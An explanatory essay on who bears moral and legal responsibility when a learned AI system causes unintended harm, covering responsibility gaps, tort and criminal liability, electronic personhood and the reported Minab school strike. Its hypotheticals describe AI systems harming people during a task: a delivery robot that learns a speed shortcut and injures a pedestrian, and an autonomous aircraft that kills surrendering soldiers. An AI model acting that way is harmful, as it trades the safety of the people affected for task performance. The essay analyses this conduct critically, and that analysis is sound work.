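# Who Is Responsible When a Learned AI System Causes Harm Nobody Intended

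## What it takes to be responsible, in morals and in law

When an AI system harms someone and no person meant it to, philosophers ask whether anyone deserves blame, and lawyers ask who must pay for the harm or face punishment. The hard cases involve learned systems, meaning software that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. A learned system can show emergent misbehaviour, which is harmful conduct that nobody instructed, deliberately trained for, or predicted in the particular case. People in both fields disagree about what follows if the system itself intended nothing. That might excuse the company that built it, or it might leave the company as the only candidate for responsibility.

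In an invented case, a developer builds a delivery robot for city pavements and trains it to bring parcels quickly without bumping into things. A courier company (the deployer) buys forty of them. One of its employees (the user) watches a dozen at a time on a screen and can stop any of them. Every month the developer retrains the robots' software on data from recent trips, and after one of these updates the robots begin cutting behind a bus shelter, which saves about forty seconds. No one programmed the shortcut or noticed it. One evening a robot comes out from behind the shelter and knocks down a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist.

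### Cause, blame, explanation, compensation

The robot caused the injury, but so did many other things, including the update, the purchase and the placement of the bus shelter. Causing a harm is not enough to make someone deserve blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the standard example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect, and who may well deserve no blame for it.

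A person can also be to blame when no one is injured. If an engineer at the developer saw the shortcut in a test log and ignored it, that engineer did something wrong even if the robot never hits anyone.

Owing an explanation is different again. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, argues that discussions of responsibility look too much at the person who acts and too little at the person on the receiving end, who can demand reasons. The pedestrian can fairly ask the courier company why its robot was behind the shelter, even if nobody there was careless. Coeckelbergh calls this answerability. (The word is slippery. The philosopher David Shoemaker uses it for judging the evaluations behind someone's act, as distinct from judging their character or their regard for others.)

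The law sometimes makes a company pay for a harm even when the company was careful, so even if nobody is to blame for the broken wrist, it doesn't follow that nobody should pay for it.

### The two conditions of blame

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions on blame. The person must have had enough control over the act, and must have known what they were doing.

In the most influential modern account of control, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, a person controls an act if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. The person need not have been able to do otherwise. Someone under hypnosis fails this test because they would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. The developer's staff easily pass it for their own decisions, but those decisions were early and general,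 about what to reward in training, how fast the robot may go, and whether to release an update without checking the new routes. Nobody steered the robot behind the shelter. The employee at the screen had a stop button, but it gave them little control because they had twelve robots to watch and perhaps a second's warning.

Coeckelbergh assumes that an AI system cannot itself be to blame, because it cannot act freely or be aware of what it is doing. He says that this is an assumption, and leaves open whether it rests on metaphysics or on social convention. If he is right, and if no human had enough control either, there is what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a responsibility gap, where it seems someone should take the blame for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it.

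Knowledge is the more contested condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill with Mary standing on it, and her arm is broken. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Philosophers disagree about how much he must have known to be responsible. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, have held that he must have believed that exactly that kind of harm could result. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. The choice between these views largely decides whether people at the robot's developer meet the condition. Nearly everyone there will have believed that a machine choosing its own way along a pavement might hurt somebody, but hardly anyone will have pictured a broken wrist behind a bus shelter.

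Ignorance can also be a person's own fault. John may have thrown away the manual unread, for example. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong they later do. A developer would commit one by releasing the update without comparing the new routes with the old. Most philosophers think that culpable ignorance is no excuse. Zimmerman argues that the benighting act is itself blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong. If they did not, they are to blame only if their ignorance traces back to an earlier act that they knew was wrong. On this view, a team that skipped the route check out of unthinking habit deserves no blame. Critics answer that this excuses too many people, such as the babysitter who forgets a child's allergy, and that it would let anyone escape blame by taking care not to think. The second objection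 is especially strong in the case of companies, which can organize their work so that nobody checks for problems.

### The routes to liability

The pedestrian's most obvious claim is in negligence, which is liability for failing to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken. It belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out its four elements for the United States:

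- Duty: the defendant owed the injured person some level of care, as drivers do to people on foot.
- Breach: the defendant fell short of it.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between the two is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury.
- Damage: the claimant suffered a harm the law recognises. A broken wrist counts. A shop that merely lost a sale because its parcel came late would find courts less willing.

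Unforeseeability is a weaker defence for the developer than it seems, even though nobody predicted the shortcut. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes a hypothetical household robot that passes an enormous number of safety tests and then injures an infant for reasons no one can discover. The paper notes that even a very small risk can be foreseeable in negligence, and that the exact mechanism need not be. It is enough that a machine sharing a room with a baby might somehow hurt the baby. The legal test is therefore close to the view of those philosophers who require only a general belief, but it is stricter, because it depends on what a reasonable defendant would have expected rather than what this one believed. The family must still prove a breach of duty. If the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution,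 they broke no duty and the family recovers nothing in negligence.

Strict liability removes that way out, because it holds people liable for harm they caused however careful they were. Its most important form here is product liability. In American law, the claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have several tests for a defective design, and the choice among them matters a great deal. But the robot left the factory without the shortcut and acquired it months later, so even before a court applies one of those tests, there is a question about whether the robot was defective when sold.

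Whether the law treats software as a product depends on the jurisdiction. For England and Wales, the fullest recent treatment is Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group under a senior judge. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce concluded that strict product liability typically applies only where the AI is built into a tangible product. The robot would therefore qualify, but a route-planning app on a courier's phone mostly would not. By contrast, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

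Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. If the employee at the screen was looking at a phone when the robot set off behind the shelter, the courier company is liable for that carelessness. The Taskforce rejected treating the robot itself as a kind of employee under English law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that one can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and a robot is not a legal person. "Non-delegable" duties, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, partly get around this limit. If the robot had run over one of the courier company's own staff in the yard, the company would probably be liable even if it had not been negligent in using the robot.

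Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that none of these routes will suit every kind of AI harm. The robot example supports their view, at least in that the pedestrian would sue a different defendant under a different rule if the story changed slightly.

### Crime and the ladder of mental states

Criminal law usually requires mens rea, the state of mind specified by a legal rule, in addition to a harmful act. The *Model Penal Code*, an American Law Institute template that many US states have drawn on, arranges these states of mind in four levels.

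| State of mind | What it takes, where the offence involves a harmful result | In the robot case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the person's conscious object | An engineer trains the robot to run people down |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the harm is practically certain | Tests show that the shortcut is bound to injure someone within weeks, and a manager releases the update anyway |
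| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A manager reads about near misses behind the shelter and keeps the update running for the sake of delivery times |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Near-miss reports arrive daily and the manager responsible never opens them |

Under the Model Penal Code, proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a rule that requires a less culpable one. If a statute names no mental state, the code requires at least recklessness. Negligence under the code is more serious than negligence in tort, because the failure to notice the risk must be a gross departure from reasonable care. Some minor offences require no mental state at all.

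These states of mind belong to people. The code counts a corporation as a person where relevant, but a corporation has no mind of its own, so the law needs a rule of attribution, which treats one party's act or state of mind as another's. The Law Commission explains that in England a company is generally guilty only if the law can attribute to it what a relevant human being did and thought, or if a special provision applies. Intentional torts are similar. Battery, for instance, requires an intentional harmful or offensive contact, and the pedestrian would have to show that a human being had that intention.

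Negligence and product liability claims don't require intent, so a developer doesn't answer either one by insisting that its robot intended nothing. That argument matters much more when a claim does require intent, because if the robot intended nothing, the intent has to be found elsewhere.

### Why a learned system is harder than a lift

Much of this would also apply to a lift or a badly programmed traffic light. With older, rule-based software, developers supply the rules and the same input gives the same output. If engineers had written the robot's routes that way, an investigator could find the line of code that sends it behind the shelter and ask who wrote it. The learned version has no such line. The shortcut is a by-product of rewarding speed, so the developer knows only how the robot tends to behave and how it performed in tests.

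Opacity makes the pedestrian's case harder to prove, mainly on causation. Companies keep technical details secret, and even experts with full access often cannot say why a large model produced a given output. Showing that better testing would have prevented the collision may therefore take expensive experts and data that the developer guards as a trade secret. The seriousness of the problem is disputed. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks the difficulties are no worse than those courts already handle elsewhere, and suggests borrowing a rule from industrial disease cases. Under that rule, where several careless parties each contributed to one harm, it can be enough that a defendant "materially contributed" to it. But the Law Gazette reported that the same group warned that liability gaps may emerge over this question of proof. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*,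 Ramakrishnan proposes that courts apply a "malfunction doctrine" in negligence cases. In product cases, such doctrines let a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, without anyone identifying the fault.

Learned systems can also change after release. Some keep learning while in use. Many do not, but their developers can retrain them, as happened with the robots in the example. After either kind of change, the software in use is no longer the version that was tested for safety last spring.

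Finally, many parties have a hand in the result. The Law Commission lists the steps: collecting data, training a model, designing a product around it, adapting the model to a task, testing, release and monitoring. A different company may handle each, possibly in a different country. Coeckelbergh adds that there are "many things" as well as many hands. If a faulty sensor misread the edge of the shelter, the learned part of the robot may not be at fault. Long supply chains are not new to the law. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the distant manufacturer had to answer for the harm, not the retailer. But nobody yet knows how much care each company in an AI supply chain owes to the person at the end of it. The Law Commission also points out that people and companies already cause plenty of harm for which no one is liable, and that a gap in liability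 needs closing only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability.

### What a lawsuit or an experiment can establish

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from litigation, and court documents differ greatly in weight. A complaint contains only one side's allegations. If the pedestrian alleges that the developer knew about the near misses, that claim is still unproven. The developer may then file a motion to dismiss, and the judge decides whether the law would offer any remedy if the alleged facts were true. If the judge rules for the pedestrian, the case continues. The ruling can be important on a point of law, but it does not establish what the developer knew.

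In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the ruling "a complete game-changer", which may prove right about the law, since the court was willing to treat the chatbot as a product. The court did not find that the chatbot was defective or that it injured anyone.

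A verdict establishes facts only for one case, on the evidence those parties brought. In a civil trial, the claim usually has to be shown to be more likely true than not. Another jury may decide a similar case differently, and the trial judge may reduce the award or an appeal court may overturn it. When an appeal court rules on a point of law, lower courts in the same jurisdiction must follow the ruling. A settlement does not decide whether the claim was right, because companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, to save costs or avoid publicity, and usually admit no fault. Courts do not have to follow expert statements like the Taskforce's, though judges may find them persuasive, and a bill has no force until a legislature passes it.

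Experiments on blame can show how people judge, but they cannot settle who deserves blame. A psychologist might give the robot story to a thousand people and find that they blame the courier company less when the robot has a human name. Whether the company deserves less blame would still be an open question. The finding would matter in practice, though, because jurors might judge the same way, and a developer's lawyers would have a reason to give the robot a human name in court.

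## The argument that learning machines leave no one to blame

Most of the examples in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) are mundane. In one, the lifts in an office tower run on software that learns from usage patterns where idle lifts should wait. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great expense. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's managers did anything wrong. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and that such cases will become more common as learning machines spread.

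### From the operating manual to the learning machine

Matthias begins with the familiar conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge. Matthias thinks an ordinary machine's operating manual determines who meets them, because it lists what the machine will do in normal use and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

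A learning machine disrupts this handover because its rules of behaviour can change during use and nobody can write them down beforehand. Matthias describes programmers gradually losing control. When they train a neural network, they give up line-by-line checks. With reinforcement learning, they must also allow mistakes, because the system learns by trial and error. An autonomous agent may then make mistakes that its maker cannot see.

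The argument has two more premises. The first is that people often cannot supervise the machine, either because it works too fast, like a system controlling sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, or because it exists to replace a missing expert, like a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. The second is that people will not give such machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work. The conclusion is that society must either blame people for what they could not control, which is unjust, or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

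The premise about learning in use fits the lift better than the delivery robot. The robot's developer decides on each update, and so has more control than the maker of a lift that rewrites its own settings. The argument still applies to the robot, because its behaviour can surprise everyone.

The standard of prediction is a weaker part of the argument. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, because it does not guarantee that a given machine will make no errors. But people rarely have such guarantees about anything they are responsible for. Being unable to predict which pedestrian will step out does not excuse a drunk driver.

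### Sparrow's war crime without a criminal

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft did not malfunction, and it had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow considers who could be charged in this case.

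He clears the programmers unless they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyer took on the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The officer who sent the weapon out looks like a better candidate. Armies already hold officers responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, because whoever orders the shot accepts that risk. Sparrow thinks this works for existing weapons. It fails, in his view, once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then answer for decisions that someone or something else made. (Researchers on automated vehicles call a person who absorbs blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple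 zone".)

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or scrap it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. If it did suffer in the right way, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person's life at risk.

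The result matters to Sparrow because he holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, the enemy's grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why, so he concludes that it is unethical to use a weapon that typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to be blamed for what they do.

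*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects that middle ground as incoherent. It argues that either the weapon makes genuine decisions and is responsible for them, or the decisions belong to the people who built and deployed it. The child soldier example is a fair answer to this, since children make real decisions for which we don't fully blame them. But it fits less well with Sparrow's larger argument, because most people who hear of a child soldier's killings readily blame the commander who armed the child.

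Johannes Himmelreich makes the same point in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). Commanders do not direct their human subordinates' every movement either, but a commander can still have enough control over a harm if it depended on the order in the right way. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, likewise looks to the chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people who each decide part of what happens. These replies most weaken the comparison with parents, because an officer usually chooses the place, the time and the weapon, while parents cannot choose where their adult children go or call them back.

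### Who pays and who deserves punishment

Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, distinguishes two gaps that this obscures. The first is that if a robot injures someone and no one is at fault, the victim may go without compensation. Legislatures can close this gap with strict liability, vicarious liability or an insurance fund. The second is that there may be no one who deserves punishment, and legislatures cannot close this gap because a statute cannot make an innocent engineer deserve it.

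Danaher's argument runs in six steps:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look for someone who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more such outcomes.
3. So people will look to punish robots, or the people who make and program them.
4. Neither the robots nor those people will deserve it.
5. Where people look for someone who deserves punishment and no one does, there is a retribution gap.
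6. So the spread of robots will open a retribution gap.

To support the first step, he cites evidence that people readily see agency in moving things, that they will pay to punish those who break a group's norms, and that they choose punishments based more on what the offender deserves than on what would deter future offenses. He worries about a mismatch between what people want and what justice permits, and one danger is that they settle for a scapegoat. He does not call for a ban on robots.

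The fourth step is the doubtful one. Danaher holds that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary negligence. So there is no retribution gap if the manager was reckless in keeping the delivery robots running. If the manager was merely careless, the pedestrian can recover damages but nobody deserves to be punished, a situation that has been common since long before robots.

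### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of several problems.

| Gap | What goes missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly take the blame for a wrong | A car with automated driving has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
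| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to each other | A doctor relies on a diagnostic system and cannot tell the patient the reasons for the diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A US state allocates welfare benefits with a contractor's software, and the contractor cannot or will not explain its mistakes |
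| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager at an IT company sincerely believes that a product's effects on privacy are not the manager's concern |

None of the four depends entirely on machine learning. A large bureaucracy can also produce harms for which no individual is to blame, and trade secrecy can deny the welfare claimant an explanation even when the software is simple. This affects what developers owe. A developer may be unable to explain a decision because nobody understands the model, which is a limit of the technology. But if it withholds an explanation because the details are commercially valuable, it has made a choice, and it should not be excused as if it were unable to explain.

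Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio had earlier worked out with Jeroen van den Hoven. It requires, first, that the people and machines together respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones. Second, one must be able to trace what the system does to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that they may have to answer for it. The delivery robot meets neither condition. Its software took into account the forty seconds it could save, but not the chance that someone would step round the bus shelter. The employee at the screen did not know about the new route, and nobody at the developer had looked at it.

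Meeting these conditions takes more than a stop button, but it does not require anyone to steer the robot by hand. They are conditions for building a system well. They do not determine who is to blame when a company ignored them, though they make it easier to say what the company should have done.

### Releasing the machine is also an act

Although nobody chose the robot's shortcut, people at the developer chose to release the update and had full control over that decision. If they knew that they could not predict the robot's routes and sent it out among pedestrians anyway, that is a reason to hold them responsible. Matthias comes close to conceding this in another footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly advertise the dangers, but he sets this aside as "a different point".

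*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press collection, argues that developers of learning systems have a duty to think harder than other designers about what might go wrong, because nobody can predict exactly what these systems will decide.

Marc Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) that no one can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous agent does, so it is useless to ask engineers to try. Even a company run by morally perfect people would have no more control than any other over what its robot did. He adds that if anyone can show that the manufacturer had some input into a particular act, the robot was not truly autonomous in that case. In his view, only autonomy in a strict sense, something like free will, produces a responsibility gap.

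This defence preserves the gap only for future machines, since by Champagne's own account nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions in this sense. The courier's robot took the shortcut because its developer rewarded speed, which is an input. So developers of present-day systems cannot use the argument to avoid blame, even if it is sound for some future machine. The gap as Champagne defends it requires more than unpredictability, though what it would take for a learned system to have intentions of its own is a separate question.

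A better objection is that releasing an unpredictable system may be reasonable. The designers of Matthias's cancer system knew it would sometimes raise a false alarm, and they made it err in that direction because a missed cancer is worse. In a district with no pathologist, releasing it was probably the right decision. If the system then frightens a healthy patient, the designers controlled the release and did nothing wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept such cases, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain. Bridges also sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as technically feasible and have respected the interests of each person exposed to it.

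Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers know roughly what reasonable care is for a bridge, but people are still arguing about what it is for AI. They are right, although the disagreement is now about where to set the standard, which is easier to settle than whether anyone could ever be responsible.

Luck also poses a difficulty. Suppose two developers release equally reckless updates, and only one of the robots hits someone, breaking their wrist. Both developers are to blame for the risk. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the developer whose robot caused the injury is more to blame, as they do about two drunk drivers of whom only one gets home safely. The appeal to the act of release doesn't settle that dispute, but it doesn't need to, because if drunk drivers can be to blame for the injuries they cause, so can developers.

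### Whether a gap would matter

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that learning machines create a gap in responsibility. He points out that holding someone responsible covers several practices, some of which can be applied to machines. People can impose sanctions on an AI system, correct its bad behavior and make sure it does better next time, much as they do with one another.

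Part of this is true. Retraining the robot to stay away from the shelter is worth doing, and the pedestrian may care about that more than about an apology. But correction is only part of what people mean by holding someone to account. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a dog that tips over a vase with its tail. Dogs can feel pain and pleasure and can be trained, yet no one thinks the dog is morally responsible for the vase. Sending the dog to obedience classes would not settle who should pay for it.

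In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs grants that responsibility gaps may occur and asks why they would be bad. He rejects the most natural answer, that people who cannot be blamed have no reason to be careful. He argues that a gap can arise only where the harm did not come from carelessness or malice, so anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious can still be blamed, however autonomous the machine was.

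Champagne objects that this position contradicts itself. He argues that a responsibility gap must bother someone to count as one, just as a calamity must, and that if being able to assign responsibility is good, being unable to assign it is bad.

This proves little as an argument about a word. Matthias's paper begins with a case in which nobody is responsible and nobody has failed morally. A technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, with a twenty-minute radio delay and a sandstorm in the way, and loses it in a hole. Society absorbs the cost. Whether it is a problem that nobody is responsible depends on the case, and a definition can't settle it.

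Champagne's practical point is stronger. He argues that the evidence of a manufacturer's negligence would normally be the harmful malfunction itself. If nobody can connect the malfunction to something the manufacturer did, the charge of negligence has no support. Königs's reassurance therefore holds only if outsiders can find out who was careless. If they can't, a careless developer escapes blame as easily as a careful one, and the incentive that Königs relies on disappears. This is a gap in proof, and test records that outsiders can access could narrow it.

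Danaher has since come to see some benefit in responsibility gaps. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he suggests that letting an algorithm make tragic choices, such as who gets a ventilator in a pandemic, could spare doctors a moral stain. Matthias disagrees in the same article, because an AI system's decisions would look impartial but reflect somebody's values. He thinks letting the AI decide is even worse than throwing dice. He also says that AI is not the main problem, since companies and the rich were already escaping responsibility without it.

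### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers think people should take responsibility for harm even when no one is to blame. Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) builds on the idea that people are morally entangled with things they did not control. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own feels partly answerable for the death in a way that a bystander does not, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Parents apologise for what their small children break. Goetze argues that computing professionals are similarly entangled with the systems they build, and should take responsibility for the harms those systems cause even where they are not to blame.

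Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing sign a "blank check" in advance, accepting responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon later does. This answers Sparrow's worry that the officer would be blamed unfairly, because someone who freely agreed to take the blame can't complain that it is unfair. It also gives the signatory a strong reason to ask hard questions about the weapon before it is deployed.

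Both proposals rely on people coming forward to accept responsibility, and people may refuse. An engineer who feels entangled with the pedestrian's broken wrist may want to apologise, but the company's lawyers may advise against anything that sounds like an admission. A general can decline to sign. Goetze can fairly criticise those who refuse for failing in a duty, but the criticism is for refusing, not for the harm itself. A legislature could make acceptance a condition of using the system, but that would create something close to strict liability.

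### The company or the machine as the one to blame

Sparrow looked for an individual to hold responsible, while Christian List also considers organisations in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On the account List developed with Philip Pettit, a group can itself be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge what is at stake, and has enough control to act on its judgement. A company with a board, procedures and records can meet these conditions even when no employee meets them alone.

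The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* on 6 March 1987 shows why this might be needed. Nearly 200 people died after the ship left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its doors open. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* lists the failures: the crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the designers had given the captain no warning light. The chapter treats this as a case of many culpable people whose shares of the blame are hard to work out. List and Pettit also consider whether the company itself was responsible. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but a prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed because English law required a senior individual whose guilt could be attributed to it. If the company was a responsible agent in its own right, the law was wrong to require a guilty individual.

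The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose data team, training team and release managers were each slightly careless. It would close many of the responsibility gaps that come from dividing up the work, but not every gap, because it would not apply to a developer that took proper care.

List argues that AI systems, like companies, might one day qualify as responsible agents. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have engineered them to function as moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability. The parallel with companies challenges Sparrow's claim that whoever bears responsibility must be able to suffer. Companies can't suffer either, so anyone who thinks they can deserve blame has to give up or weaken that claim.

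Even so, there are practical reasons to treat the two differently. A fine costs a company's owners money, and its managers can respond by changing how the company works. A delivery robot owns nothing, and scrapping it penalizes the courier company, which loses the price of a robot. Scrapping it also would not deter the other thirty-nine, which run the same software and will keep using the shortcut until the developer retrains them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues on philosophical grounds for punishing sophisticated machines, but with present systems it is hard to name anything punishment would achieve that retraining or fining the company would not.

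European politicians briefly took up the idea of electronic personhood, a legal status for robots resembling that of companies. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider it as a long-term option for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would then be responsible for compensating for the damage they caused. The idea appeals because victims would have one defendant, backed by compulsory insurance or a fund, and would not have to work out which company in a long supply chain made the mistake. A robot would not need feelings to be a legal person, since companies are legal persons without being conscious.

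More than 150 experts in AI, robotics and law signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018. The main danger is that a robot would have only as much money as its makers chose to give it. A developer could put a small sum into each robot, leave injured people to claim against the robot, and keep the profits. Insurance could compensate victims just as well without making the robot a legal person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count electronic personhood among the forms of "legal solutionism", which change liability rules but leave everyone's moral habits as they were. In October 2020 the European Parliament changed its position and said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

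### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead vary. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) reports that at least 120 children died, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175 deaths in all.

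The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into a single picture, and suggests which unit should strike a target and how. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

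President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran", ProPublica reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the matter was under investigation, and US Central Command would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether AI had played a role. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

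Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from journalists and unnamed officials. An official told NPR that a preliminary military assessment put the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). According to the Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, years after the military had classified it as a naval facility, but the note never reached the people who needed it. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's September report that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI as a cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The Semafor and Bloomberg reports do not necessarily conflict, because overreliance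 on AI is a human error.

If these reports are right, Minab is a poor example of the gap that Matthias described. His argument concerns machines that behave in ways nobody could have foreseen, whereas the dangers of using an out-of-date target list and cutting the staff who check it are foreseeable. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, a law-of-war standard that can be breached without anyone intending to hit a school. This is an advocacy group's judgement, not a court's finding. Sparrow's paper discusses a closer case, in which a pilot makes the final decision but depends on a computer to tell friend from foe. He asks whether the pilot is still responsible if the computer is wrong. The same question applies at Minab to whoever approved the target, and to whoever decided that approval could take seconds when it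 used to take hours.

The clearest gap at Minab is in public accountability, and it can be explained without a neural network. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the investigation's findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes members of Congress asking for them. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. On 26 November, after the elections, Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished. Until the Pentagon releases them, the public cannot know whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or who approved it.

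## Which liability rule gives developers reason to take care

The prospect of paying for the pedestrian's broken wrist might have led someone to check the robot's new route beforehand, whoever deserves the blame. Economists who study accident law care mostly about this incentive. They treat damages as a price and compare liability rules by what a company would do under each if it only wanted to keep its costs down.

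### The Hand formula

In 1947 an American appeal court had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault for leaving the barge unattended in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). Under this formula, omitting the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists compare the cost of each one with the expected harm it prevents.

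Suppose the robot's developer can pay $9,000 to check an update's routes against the old ones before release. Without the check, the update has a 5% chance of causing a serious injury, which would cost the victim $400,000. One check lowers the chance to 2%, and a second $9,000 check lowers it to 1%.

| Checks | Cost of checking | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
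| One | $9,000 | $8,000 | $17,000 |
| Two | $18,000 | $4,000 | $22,000 |

The first check costs $9,000 and prevents $12,000 of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. The second also costs $9,000 but prevents only $4,000 of expected harm, so a reasonable developer can skip it.

Strict liability leads to the same amount of checking. The developer pays for every injury, so it bears the full amount in the last column, which is lowest with one check. If the court is well informed and the company can pay, strict liability makes companies no more careful than negligence does, although people often expect otherwise.

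### How many updates, how many robots

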